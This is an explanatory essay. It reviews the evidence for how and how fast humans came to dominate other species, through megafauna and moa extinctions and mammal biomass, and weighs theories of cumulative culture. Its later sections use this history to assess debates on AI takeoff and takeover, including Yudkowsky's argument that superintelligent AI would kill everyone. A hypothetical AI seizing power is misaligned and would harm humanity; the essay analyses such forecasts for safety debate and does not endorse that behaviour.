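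*Circling the drain* gives a human population of about 4 million for 11,000 years ago, when farming began. At 50 kilograms each, those people would have weighed 200,000 tonnes, about 0.2 percent of the weight of the land mammals then alive. By then, many of the largest animals on several continents had disappeared.

### The loss of large animals

The disappearance of large land animals, or megafauna, is the first worldwide sign of human dominance. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) lists 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more. Only 11 survived to AD 1000, including the elephants, the hippopotamus and four species of rhinoceros. The extinct species include mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant relative of the wombat. On the continents, very few mammal species under 10 kilograms died out.

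The losses came at different times in different places. In Australia and New Guinea, they mostly happened between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. In the Americas, they began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, and a few species lasted until 7,000 to 5,000 years ago. Large animals disappeared from the Antilles about 4,000 years ago, from Madagascar about 1,000 years ago, and from New Zealand about 600 years ago. Africa and southern Asia lost the fewest.

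This pattern suggests that people were responsible. Where no earlier human species had lived, well-dated extinctions always fall around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, according to Svenning and colleagues. Losses were worst where the animals had never met humans of any kind. Hunting also explains why large animals suffered most, since they breed too slowly to easily replace those killed.

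### The case for climate

The last ice age brought violent swings in climate, and some evidence links them to the losses. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* describes evidence that environmental change made species more vulnerable, but *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* describes the evidence from South America as inconclusive. In southeastern Brazil, large plant-eaters declined while the climate was becoming wetter. Researchers can detect this decline from the spores of fungi that grow on dung, which become scarce in lake mud when there is less dung.

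The main difficulty for the climate explanation is that earlier climate swings did much less damage. Elephants and their relatives lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, through many ice ages, before disappearing from both continents. Earlier glaciations were sometimes colder, and they killed off trees and molluscs but did not hit large animals especially hard. Many of the species that died out lived in warm regions and ate a wide range of plants. The spores also show declines when the climate was stable, including one in Australia 41,000 years ago and one in eastern North America before the sharp cold spell that began about 12,900 years ago.

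Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, tested the two explanations on 139 large species that survived. An animal inherits one copy of its genome from each parent. In a small population, the two copies tend to share a recent ancestor and differ little, so the differences between one animal's two copies show roughly how large the breeding population was at various times in the past. By this measure, 91 percent of the species had declined. In their overall model, populations fell by only about 3 percent between 1 million and 50,000 years ago, and by a further 89 percent after that.

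The team then fitted each species' population size between 742,000 and 100,000 years ago to temperature and rainfall, and used the fit to predict population sizes over the last 100,000 years. The predictions were good until about 75,000 years ago and got steadily worse after that. In the last 25,000 years, populations were far smaller than predicted from climate. Of 32 models that used climate, human arrival or both, the best used human arrival alone.

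This is good evidence that average temperature and rainfall weren't the main cause, but weaker evidence that humans were. Any other harm to large animals that began at about the right time would fit nearly as well, and windows of 25,000 years are too wide to reveal the effect of a short cold spell. In the Americas, the declines began before the earliest known arrival of people, which Bergman and colleagues attribute either to cooling or to people arriving earlier than that. A population that splits into isolated groups can also look as if it had shrunk. Bergman and Svenning co-wrote both papers, so the two findings aren't independent.

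Even with these reservations, human pressure explains the pattern much better than climate does. It accounts for both the size of the species that died out and the order in which the continents lost them. Climate may have determined when some weakened populations disappeared. Researchers have mostly used simulations to try to estimate how quickly people could have caused the extinctions.

### Fast and slow overkill in North America

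The geoscientist Paul Martin proposed the fastest version. In *The Discovery of America* (1973), he imagined a band of hunters who entered the continent from the north and found animals with no fear of people. With so much food, their numbers grew by up to 3.4 percent a year, doubling about every 20 years. They were most numerous along a front 160 kilometres deep, where there were 0.4 people per square kilometre. As they killed off the game, the front moved south at 16 kilometres a year, passing any one place in ten years. It reached the Gulf of Mexico in 350 years and the tip of South America in about a thousand.

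That is about sixteen times as fast as farming later spread across Europe. If the hunters had moved at random, as in Fisher's equation, they would have had to scatter more than a hundred times as widely as early farmers did. Martin's front could move so fast only because hunger drove people forward.

*New World Pleistocene Extinctions* summarises three objections to this model, which became known as "blitzkrieg": its figures for population density, growth and killing were too high, it had people arriving too late, and its single advancing front was too simple. The White Sands footprints have since made the second objection much stronger, because they imply that people and large animals shared the continent for up to 10,000 years. Svenning and colleagues favour hunting as the main cause, but they too reject blitzkrieg as an account of whole continents. South American kill sites alone span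 about 10,000 years. Some local declines were rapid, however.

Critics also pointed to the small number of kill sites in North America. Martin replied that such a fast extinction would leave few, which the critics thought made his theory impossible to refute. *More on overkill, the associational critique, and the North American megafaunal record* gives a better answer by counting only the period when people and the animals overlapped. For that period, extinct species turn up at kill and scavenging sites about as often as expected from their abundance in the fossil record. Australia remains a problem because it has no known kill sites. *Australia's First Peoples* reports that a cut kangaroo bone once seen as evidence of hunting was probably cut after it had dried out or fossilised, perhaps by people collecting fossils.

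The palaeontologist John Alroy showed in 2001 that hunters need not have been numerous or fast to drive large animals extinct. He simulated 41 species of large North American plant-eaters, each with its own characteristics, and a human population that grew slowly and put limited effort into hunting. The simulated hunters took the animals they met rather than seeking out particular species. Scientific American's *Humans Drove Mammoths and Other Megafauna to Extinction* reports that the simulation correctly predicted whether 32 of the 41 species would survive. According to Gallessich's *Humans Hunted Mammals to Extinction in North America* (2001), most of the losses were spread over about a thousand years, between 13,000 and 12,000 years ago. Alroy thought this was too slow for the hunters to have noticed.

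Hunting can drive a species extinct even if deaths exceed births only slightly. If a species can grow by at most 3 percent a year and hunters kill 4 percent, it shrinks by 1 percent a year, and a population of a million would disappear in about 1,400 years. The hunters don't starve as mammoths become rare, because they can live on deer and bison, which breed faster, and they still kill the occasional mammoth they come across.

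Alroy's model correctly predicted the fate of 32 of the 41 species, but simply predicting that every species would die out would have been right for about 30. The model assumes that people arrived at about the time of the Clovis hunters, and it leaves out climate. It shows that modest hunting could have caused the extinctions, but not that it did. Alroy argued that the extinctions were unavoidable, but this is true only within the range of hunting and growth rates he tried.

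### The moa of New Zealand

New Zealand is the best place to time an extinction, because people arrived so recently that the dates of their arrival and of the extinction are both known to within a few decades. Its largest land animals were the moa, nine species of flightless birds weighing about 20 to 250 kilograms. *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa* (2014) calls them the only megafauna of the period whose extinction humans clearly caused.

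Archaeologists used to think that moa survived alongside people for about 600 years. That estimate fell when a review of radiocarbon dates moved the first settlement of New Zealand from the tenth or eleventh century to the late thirteenth. In 2000, Richard Holdaway and Chris Jacomb tested whether a small group of settlers could have killed all the birds so quickly. Rose (2000), in *No Moa*, describes their model, which started with 158,000 moa. In the model, 100 settlers drove the birds extinct within 160 years without any loss of habitat, and 200 settlers who also cleared land did so in 50 years. These estimates are conservative because the model left out the eggs people ate and the birds killed by their dogs and rats.

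Perry, Wheeler and colleagues (2014), in *A high-precision chronology for the rapid extinction of New Zealand moa*, measured the time between human settlement and the moa's extinction. They used the 111 best of 653 radiocarbon dates on moa remains to estimate when the last birds died, allowing for birds that lived later than the most recent remains found. They dated settlement from the droppings of Pacific rats and seeds the rats had gnawed, since the rats arrived with people. Hunting ended about 150 years after settlement, when moa had become too rare to be worth pursuing, and the last birds died about 50 years later. Landcare Research's *New study reveals timing for rapid and widespread extinction* (2014) dates settlement to the mid-thirteenth century and extinction to between 1420 and 1470, most likely 1440 to 1445.

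By one estimate, New Zealand had no more than 2,000 people, or about one per hundred square kilometres, before moa disappeared from the habitable parts of the eastern South Island. Perry's team calculated that 100 settlers whose numbers grew by 1 percent a year could have exterminated 58,000 moa within 200 years if each person killed five birds a year. They would have killed 500 birds a year at first, less than 1 percent of the moa population, and about 2,200 a year after 150 years, when far fewer moa were left. Holdaway and Jacomb started with nearly three times as many birds and got a similar answer, so the result doesn't depend much on the initial number of moa.

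The hunters also weighed less in total than their prey. At 50 kilograms each, 2,000 people weigh 100 tonnes. The 58,000 moa alive when people arrived would have weighed more than ten times as much, even at only 20 kilograms each.

Researchers disagree about whether all moa species disappeared at the same time. Perry and colleagues found little difference in when the smallest and largest moa disappeared, or between distant sites. For *Ecological dynamics of moa extinctions reveal convergent refugia*, Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues ran hundreds of thousands of simulations and kept those that matched the fossils. In an article carried by RNA News, the team suggests that Mantell's moa died out within about 100 years of human arrival and that all moa were gone within three centuries. The last populations of every species probably lived in cold mountains that people seldom visited.

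In *Was extinction of New Zealand's avian megafauna an unavoidable consequence*, Tomlinson's team concluded that people probably killed only 4 to 6 percent of the moa each year and took some eggs. The moa would have survived only if the settlers had left at least half of the country alone and taken no more than 1 percent of the birds a year elsewhere.

We can't directly apply the two centuries that the moa's extinction took in New Zealand to North America, because continents gave animals more room to escape and their first human inhabitants had different tools and habits. But the moa's extinction shows that a tiny population can eliminate the largest animals around it within a few generations, even with no plan to dominate them.

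### People and livestock outweigh wild mammals

Humans came to dominate by weight much later. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) estimates that land mammals, nearly all of them wild, weighed about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago and 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago. Wild land mammals weighed about 50 million tonnes in 1850 and weigh about 20 million today. On these figures, most of the giant species disappeared before farming began, but most of the decline in wild mammals' total weight came afterwards.

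The older figures are very uncertain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* traces them to a single calculation from 2008, whose author simply chose the inputs that seemed most reasonable. Bergman and colleagues used genomes to estimate that large mammals alone once contained about 30 million tonnes of carbon, equivalent to roughly 200 million tonnes of live animals, and have since lost 95 percent of that. When they adjusted their method to match nineteenth-century numbers of bison and elephants, the total rose a hundredfold to 95 billion animals, or more than 600 per square kilometre of land, which is hard to believe.

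*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* estimates human biomass from population by age and data on height and body mass. Its whale estimates come from models based on centuries of catches (Daily Maverick, 2025). Records for wild land mammals are patchier. Even today, researchers have whole-population counts for only about 6 percent of these species, though that includes most of the heavy ones. A statistical model estimates the rest.

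By these estimates, people and livestock together weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, as did wild mammals, and now weigh more than five times that. Wild mammals have since fallen by more than half, according to the paper's summary, and the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) gives their current weight as 60 million tonnes.

Even the current total weight of wild mammals is disputed. Critics used local population densities to calculate that 158 species alone weigh 55 million tonnes. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argued that ten species made up about 85 percent of this weight, and that the method implies far more animals than most experts accept. If the critics are right, the human share would be a few percentage points lower, but people and livestock would still outweigh wild mammals many times over.

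The date of parity depends largely on whether whales are counted. Of the 200 million tonnes of wild mammals in 1850, about 130 million lived in the sea. On land, people and livestock already outweighed wild mammals about four to one, so they must have reached parity earlier. In 1850, there were about 160 kilograms of people and livestock for every living person. If that ratio had held in earlier centuries, people and livestock would have matched 50 to 90 million tonnes of wild land mammals when the world had roughly 300 to 560 million people, between about AD 1000 and 1600. This range is approximate because people may have kept more or fewer animals then.

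Humans became dominant at sea through industrial whaling. The total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70 percent since 1850, mostly in the mid-twentieth century. Only about 2 percent of their species have gone extinct, so extinction counts greatly understate the decline.

On land, humans and their livestock did more than replace wild mammals. The total weight of land mammals is now about nine times what it was 100,000 years ago, because farmers cleared land, bred more productive crops and later used fossil fuels to make fertiliser. The weight that people and livestock have added since 1850 is several times that of all the wild mammals alive in 1850.

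The recovery of some animal populations shows human control more directly than weight does, because whether they grow or shrink now depends largely on what people decide. Svenning and colleagues report that grey wolves in Europe have increased by more than 1,800 percent since the 1960s, and beavers by more than 16,000 percent, as people became more tolerant of them. Some whale populations have partly recovered since the International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986.

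### Early changes to the land

Other researchers find human influence on the land long before 1850. For *Archaeological assessment reveals Earth's early transformation through land use* (2019), Stephens, Fuller and colleagues in the ArchaeoGLOBE project asked more than 250 archaeologists how people had used the land in 146 regions at intervals from 10,000 years ago to 1850. They concluded that hunter-gatherers, farmers and herders had transformed much of the planet by 3,000 years ago, considerably earlier than in the reconstructions most climate scientists used. The answers rest on expert judgement, and coverage was thinner for poorer and less-studied regions.

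Ellis, Gauthier and colleagues looked further back in *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years* (2021). They mapped past populations and land use and concluded that people already lived on nearly three-quarters of the Earth's land 12,000 years ago, including more than 90 percent of tropical woodland. But people can live in a place without dominating it. A few families who burn undergrowth and hunt deer change a forest, but much less than farmers who cut it down. The maps also rely on models of where people lived rather than counts. The evidence for dominance is therefore better for 3,000 years ago, while the 12,000-year date shows how far people had spread.

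Farming and later land use also reduced the amount of vegetation on land. *Circling the drain* cites an estimate that its total weight has fallen by about half since farming began.

### Eight answers to how long it took

The table below compares these measures. Measuring time in generations allows comparisons with organisms that breed much faster. Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023), in *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years*, estimated that parents were on average 26.9 years old when their children were born, so the table uses 27 years per generation. The settlers of New Zealand exterminated the moa in about seven generations. The Delta variant's rise time in Britain was 17 to 30 days, or about three to six generations of the virus if each infection led to the next in about five days.

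The slowest entries cover the whole world, so they include tens of thousands of years before people had reached most of it. The extinction of the moa is the best-measured case of how quickly people overwhelmed large animals after arriving, but it happened on islands and late in human history. The fastest entry starts with industrialization, when people already dominated most of the land.

| Measure | Start | Dominance reached | Years | Generations |
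|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and livestock match the weight of all wild mammals | First *Homo sapiens*, about 300,000 years ago | 1850s | about 300,000 | about 11,000 |
| Most of the large-animal losses on the continents | Lasting spread out of Africa, about 55,000 years ago | about 10,000 years ago | about 45,000 | about 1,700 |
| People and livestock match the weight of wild land mammals | First farming, about 11,500 years ago | about AD 1000 to 1600 | about 11,000 | about 400 |
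| People have transformed much of the land | First farming, about 11,500 years ago | about 3,000 years ago | about 8,500 | about 300 |
| Large-animal losses in North America, in Alroy's simulation | about 13,000 years ago | about 12,000 years ago | about 1,000 | about 40 |
| Extinction of the moa | Settlement of New Zealand, mid-thirteenth century | about 1440 to 1445 | just under 200 | about 7 |
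| People and livestock go from half to 95 percent of mammal weight | 1850s | 2020s | about 170 | about 6 |
| People and livestock match the weight of all wild mammals | First industrial economy, about 1760 | 1850s | about 90 | about 3 |

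## Why humans rose: a sudden threshold or slow accumulation

People who expect a sudden AI takeover often cite humans as a precedent, as do people who expect gradual change. Human brains closely resemble those of other apes, yet humans now decide whether chimpanzees survive, which suggests that a small improvement in thinking can bring enormous power. But humans spent most of their history slowly accumulating knowledge. Which lesson applies to AI depends on what drove the human rise, and archaeologists disagree on the cause.

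### A late change in the brain

Archaeologists call the habits that set recent humans apart from earlier ones "behavioural modernity". They look for it in art, body ornaments, pigments, grave goods, bone tools and long-distance trade. *Expanding the causal menu* recounts that for a long time most archaeologists believed these habits appeared together in Europe about 50,000 years ago, in a "revolution".

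The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that this revolution began with a genetic mutation about 50,000 years ago, which changed the brain and made fully modern language or thought possible. By then, people with modern-looking skeletons had lived in Africa for well over 100,000 years, but Klein found that they had behaved differently from later people. In South Africa, earlier hunters mostly killed eland, a docile antelope, and seldom fished, whereas later ones killed more buffalo and wild pigs, which are dangerous, and caught many fish. A late mutation would explain why modern behaviour appeared so long after modern anatomy, and why people then spread across Eurasia and replaced the Neanderthals.

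Other researchers also see a threshold but date it earlier. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* puts the start of steady innovation at about 100,000 years ago, when people in Africa mixed ochre into pigments and pierced shells to wear. By about 80,000 years ago, people at Blombos Cave in South Africa were engraving geometric patterns on plaques. Before this period, each new technology was followed by hundreds of thousands of years with little change. *Karl Pribram, the James Arthur Lectures, and What Makes Us Human* calls the arrival of symbolic thought a "qualitative leap", and treats earlier blades, pigment grinding and long-distance exchange as products of a mind that was complex but not yet symbolic. This view is hard to test because its supporters can classify almost any early find as non-symbolic.

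Even a single decisive mutation would have needed time to spread. Suppose it began as one copy among 20,000 and its carriers left 5 percent more offspring per generation. By the replacement formula, it would reach 80 percent of the population after about 225 generations, or some 6,000 years. With an advantage of 1 percent, it would take about 30,000 years.

### Piecemeal change in Africa

In *The revolution that wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that the revolution seemed sudden because archaeologists had mostly looked at Europe. Modern humans arrived there late and brought their habits with them, so the change was abrupt. Large plant-eating dinosaurs appear suddenly in the Polish rocks for the same reason. In Africa, McBrearty and Brooks found the same habits appearing one by one. Blades and ground pigment went back more than 250,000 years, and barbed bone points from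 the Congo about 90,000.

*On the antiquity of language* likewise calls the revolution a myth. It adds that Neanderthals in Spain pierced shells and coloured them with ochre about 50,000 years ago, long before they met modern humans there. If so, ornaments don't require a mutation that only modern humans had. *What made us “hunter-gatherers of words”* criticises the reasoning behind the late date. It says researchers assumed that cave painting and complex tools required modern language, largely because they couldn't imagine how else people could have made them.

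Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will reviewed the African evidence again in *The revolution that still isn't* (2023). They also rejected a single threshold, but found no steady progress across the continent. Innovations appeared at different times in different regions, and some later disappeared. In southern Africa, people gave up some elaborate toolmaking traditions about 60,000 years ago. Scerri and Will concluded that people had similar mental capacities throughout, and that population size and contact between populations strongly influenced which skills they used.

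These reversals are difficult for Klein's theory to explain, since a useful mutation should persist once it has spread through the population. Genetics poses another problem, because all living people have the capacity for language and art, yet the ancestors of some southern African peoples began to separate from those of everyone else well over 100,000 years ago. A mutation from 50,000 years ago would have had to spread between populations that were already partly separate. Klein's critics have shown that the archaeological evidence doesn't require a sudden change in the brain, but they haven't shown that the brain stopped evolving.

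### How culture accumulates

If people's brains stayed much the same, their growing power must have come from what they learned from each other. Many animals learn from each other too, but in cumulative culture, according to *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, people build on earlier innovations until they have skills that nobody could invent alone. Researchers call this the ratchet effect, because each generation starts where the last one stopped.

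The ratchet works only if people copy accurately. Suppose a skill passes from one person to the next until someone copies it wrong, and each learner gets it right with probability p. On average, the chain will include 1/(1 − p) people who have the skill, counting the first. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo points out that raising p from 90 to 95 percent doubles the length of the chain. Here it goes from 10 people to 20, and at 99 percent it reaches 100. Accuracy matters even more for complicated skills. If people copy each step correctly 95 percent of the time, they get all of a six-step procedure right 74 percent of the time, but an eighteen-step procedure only 40 percent.

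Gradual improvement in copying can therefore produce a threshold. If each skilled person teaches two others and each pupil succeeds 49 percent of the time, every 100 skilled people leave 98 successors, and the skill eventually dies out. At 51 percent they leave 102, and it can spread. But a commenter on Ngo's essay objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. Catching a fish might cross the threshold long before building a house, so the total number of skills could still grow smoothly. Ngo agreed that the threshold argument isn't conclusive, but thought accurate copying matters more when one skill is a prerequisite for the next.

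Population size also matters, because larger groups have more chances to produce an exceptional learner. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled this in 2004. In his model, N people all try to copy the most skilled person in their group. Most do worse, with the most likely result falling short by an amount α. Results vary by an amount β, so a few learners may surpass their teacher. The skill of the best person then changes in each generation by an average of

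Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The skill improves only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). That threshold is about 620 people for a skill with α/β = 7 and about 4,550 for a harder one with α/β = 9. A connected population of 4,000 would keep improving the first skill and gradually lose the second. If the same 4,000 people split into ten isolated groups, they would lose both.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and when Europeans arrived its roughly 4,000 inhabitants had one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded. Their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish, but both disappear from the island's archaeological sites between about 4,000 and 3,000 years ago. Henrich argued that there were too few Tasmanians to maintain the more difficult skills.

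Critics replied that Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because seals and other animals were better food, in which case they had lost nothing they needed. Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues argued in 2016 that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity. They questioned the assumption that everyone learns from the most skilled person, because children in many societies learn mainly from their parents. When they do, a larger population helps much less. Comparisons between living or recent societies give mixed results. Among ten island societies in Oceania, those with more people had more kinds of fishing gear, but among hunter-gatherers elsewhere, the risk of running out of food predicts toolkits better than population does.

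The result also depends on how one defines complexity. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* defines it by how much the parts of a skill depend on each other. If changing one step tends to spoil the others, adding more learners may not help much, because few of their changes will be improvements. Henrich's model still shows that a population can lose knowledge without any change in its members' brains. Tasmania is weak evidence that this has happened, because it is a single case with several plausible explanations.

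### When stone tools became too complex to reinvent

Paige and Perreault (2024) tried to date the start of cumulative culture in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*. They counted the steps, or "procedural units", needed to make stone tools from the past 3.3 million years. They compared these with tools that individuals can make without cumulative culture: the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, tools made by inexperienced people in experiments, and stones flaked at random (ASU News, *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution*, 2024). The comparison tools took one to six steps.

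| Period | Steps to make a tool |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

The figures for the oldest tools come from Scientific American and the others from ASU News. Toolmaking did not clearly exceed what individuals can manage alone until after about 600,000 years ago. Other evidence fits this date. In the same broad period, people regularly used fire and hearths, and they attached stone blades to handles, a skill that *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* describes as very hard to learn just by watching.

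Cumulative culture may have begun earlier, since people could have built up knowledge of plants, animals or woodworking long before this accumulation showed in their stone tools. The baseline may also be too high, because the inexperienced toolmakers had modern brains and had grown up among tools. Early hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) might have needed culture even for procedures of fewer than six steps.

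Toolmakers could also pass on a technique for a very long time without improving it much. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found that the record of the Oldowan, the oldest African toolmaking tradition, has no gap long enough to suggest that people forgot how to make stone tools. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* compared how deeply people and chimpanzees nest actions within other actions when they use tools. By this measure, Oldowan toolmaking was closer to chimpanzee tool use than to the later Acheulean tradition. So hominins seem to have learned from each other for more than a million years before their knowledge visibly accumulated.

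If Paige and Perreault are right, crossing the threshold did not bring quick dominance, because cumulative culture began about 300,000 years before *Homo sapiens* and more than 500,000 years before most of the large-animal extinctions. Cumulative culture may also predate the split between modern humans and Neanderthals, who never dominated their surroundings as modern humans did.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on apes and humans

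Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses human evolution to argue that better thinking can bring abrupt gains in power. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he reasons that large brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection would have stopped enlarging them if each addition had brought much less benefit than the one before. Hominin brains kept growing, so the benefits must not have shrunk much, presumably because the wiring was improving as well. This argument is more careful than the common summary of it, that a brain a few times larger makes its owner vastly more capable.

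Yudkowsky went further in an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10 percent of their effect on the environment. Natural selection favoured brains that were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, and those brains could also build nuclear power plants. Because evolution adds only a limited number of genes at a time, he concluded that a fairly small change in brain design must be able to bring ability in many fields at once, and that AI developers might come across a similar change.

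Paul Christiano argues in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that technological ability rose quickly in human evolution because selection had previously favoured it only weakly. Chimpanzees were selected for how many offspring they left, and skill at technology or passing on knowledge contributed little to that. Simple changes that would have made them much better at technology could therefore have remained available until circumstances changed and selection favoured them. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to improve more smoothly. Systems almost as good as the most powerful ones would arrive first and would already be changing the world.

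Christiano calls this a "slow takeoff", where takeoff means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He defines it as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The name can mislead, because doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, compared with the 3 percent he gives as the present rate. Both men expect change far faster than anything in economic history, and they disagree mainly about how much warning there will be.

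Yudkowsky accepts that progress may look different when developers aim for general ability, and he thinks it plausible that AI will become general while still weaker than humans. But he says Christiano never explains why useful early systems should appear years, rather than days, before much more powerful ones. He asks which earlier company had 95 percent of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value. A smooth change in a physical process can still have abrupt results. In a nuclear reactor, the reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron on average, and grows if each produces slightly more.

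Ngo tested Christiano's reply by asking why chimpanzees lack advanced culture. He gave a 40 percent chance that the main reason is that culture isn't useful to animals without better general and social skills, 45 percent that selection didn't directly favour it, and 15 percent that it was too complex for them to acquire. Only the second explanation clearly supports Christiano. Ngo also doubted that developers would notice every simple improvement. For example, researchers neglected neural networks for years after *Perceptrons*, a book criticising them, appeared in 1969. If computing power keeps growing while researchers overlook an important idea, the jump will be larger when someone finds it.

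In the discussion of Ngo's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that Christiano's argument depends on developers selecting for the right thing, even clumsily, and not on their being cleverer than evolution. He and Ngo considered a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys to progress much more smoothly than human ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking the path would be about as abrupt.

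Yudkowsky is right that humans show what a modestly changed ape brain can eventually do, but the gap he describes is today's. About 11,000 years ago, people with essentially modern brains made up roughly 0.2 percent of the weight of land mammals. Most of the gap in numbers and technology opened after that, with little change in the brain. He acknowledges that people added new "cognitive tech" such as writing and science, and notes that 10,000 years is a moment in evolutionary time. But people were accumulating knowledge throughout that period, which spans some 370 human generations.

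Christiano is right that a sudden rise in a trait that selection had not favored is poor evidence about a trait that developers deliberately pursue. His argument removes a reason to expect a jump, but it doesn't show that progress will be smooth.

### Whether AI has already inherited human culture

If humans rose because they learned to share knowledge, AI systems may already have made the equivalent jump. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues this in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, where a "sharp left turn" is a sudden, general leap in ability. He notes that an animal learns throughout its life but loses nearly all of that learning when it dies. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion small adjustments in 20 years, at two per second, while genes change only once per generation. If people pass on one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture advances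 about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

In his account, humans surged ahead because they stopped losing this knowledge. AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They train each new model on a large part of what people have written, and they spend most of their computing power training a single large model rather than millions of short-lived ones. Each leading model also uses far more computing power than its predecessor. If each used four times as much, all the earlier models combined would have used only a third as much as the newest, so reusing their training perfectly would not bring a huge leap.

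Pope's estimate treats an adjustment in one brain as at least equal to a generation of natural selection, but nobody knows how the two compare. He also overstates how much learning other animals lose between generations, since many of them learn from parents and companions. There must be a reason why such learning accumulated in humans but not in chimpanzees.

Pope concludes that, once we know what caused the human leap and that AI development lacks it, we shouldn't cite evolution in AI forecasts at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objected that this standard would rule out most arguments from precedent. Pope defended it with the example of a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers learn nothing about their own cars from those explosions. That example works because everyone knows why the cars explode,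 but researchers still disagree about why humans rose, so the human case can't be dismissed so completely.

A commenter on another copy of Pope's essay, *evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. Early humans had to create their culture as they went along, but AI systems can draw on an enormous store of it at once, and may be using only a fraction of it. The commenter doubted that copies of himself at 12 would produce much of value if they spent a thousand years reading the internet. He thought copies of himself at 19 might, because they would be better at choosing what to study and at building on each other's work. If AI systems crossed a similar threshold, everything they had already read could suddenly become more useful.

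So the same store of knowledge could make a jump more or less likely, depending on how much of it AI systems already use. Pope thinks AI systems might still cause a fast takeoff by doing AI research or gathering better training data, but he expects smaller jumps than the one culture gave humans.

### What our own existence can tell us

The fact that blind evolution produced human intelligence doesn't by itself show that intelligence is fairly easy to find. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2012) points out an observer selection effect: only intelligent beings can ask how easily intelligence evolves, so they will always find that it evolved on their own planet. Suppose it arises on one in ten suitable planets in one possible universe, and on one in a trillion in another. If both universes are large enough, both contain observers, and all of those observers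 will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet.

How much this weakens the argument depends on a disputed question about probability. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour possible universes that contain more observers like us. If both universes had the same number of suitable planets, the first would get a hundred billion times as much weight as the second, and we could conclude that intelligence evolves fairly easily. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist, and extra observers by themselves don't make a universe more likely. Our existence is then weak evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

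Shulman and Bostrom found better evidence in other animals. Octopuses and crows evolved good memory and problem-solving separately from humans. We would exist even if they had not, so the selection effect doesn't account for their abilities. But neither group built up a technological culture, so they are stronger evidence about the early steps towards human intelligence than about the last one.

Observer selection weakens the claim that developers will easily find the crucial change, because human ancestors may have been extremely lucky. The evidence for how abruptly power grew after that change has to come from the archaeological record, and observer selection doesn't alter it.

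### Yudkowsky and Soares's case without a threshold

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the book, answers its title question with "Probably". It notes that human brains have the same main parts as chimpanzee brains but are three or four times as large, and that they grew gradually. It says nobody knows which change mattered most or how close AI is to anything similar.

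But Yudkowsky and Soares need only the premise that AI systems will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly. They treat a possible threshold mainly as a reason to act early, since people might have little time left once the danger became obvious. Their conclusion therefore doesn't depend on what happened to early humans, but they still have to show that people would fail to use the extra time in a slow takeoff. During a gradual rise, developers could study weaker systems and correct mistakes, and governments could respond.

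According to the supplement, OpenAI's language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, if an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is correct. That is far more than the size difference between chimpanzee and human brains. AI could therefore cross a size threshold very quickly, but growth on that scale was not enough by itself to produce a takeover.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

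If Klein is right, geneticists studying ancient DNA should find a variant that affects the brain, is almost universal in living people, and spread around the time he proposes. The gene FOXP2, which is involved in speech, once seemed a good candidate, but Neanderthals had the same version of the protein. If population and contact were more important, new skills should appear where groups grew or met and disappear where they became isolated. To test this without circular reasoning, archaeologists would need population estimates that don't rely on the tools.

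If Christiano is right, AI systems slightly behind the best ones will be nearly as useful, and weaker systems will transform the economy before much stronger ones exist. On Yudkowsky's view, successive designs could improve for a long time with little effect on the world before one has a huge effect. A steady rise in test scores would not show which view is correct, because the systems' practical power could still change abruptly.

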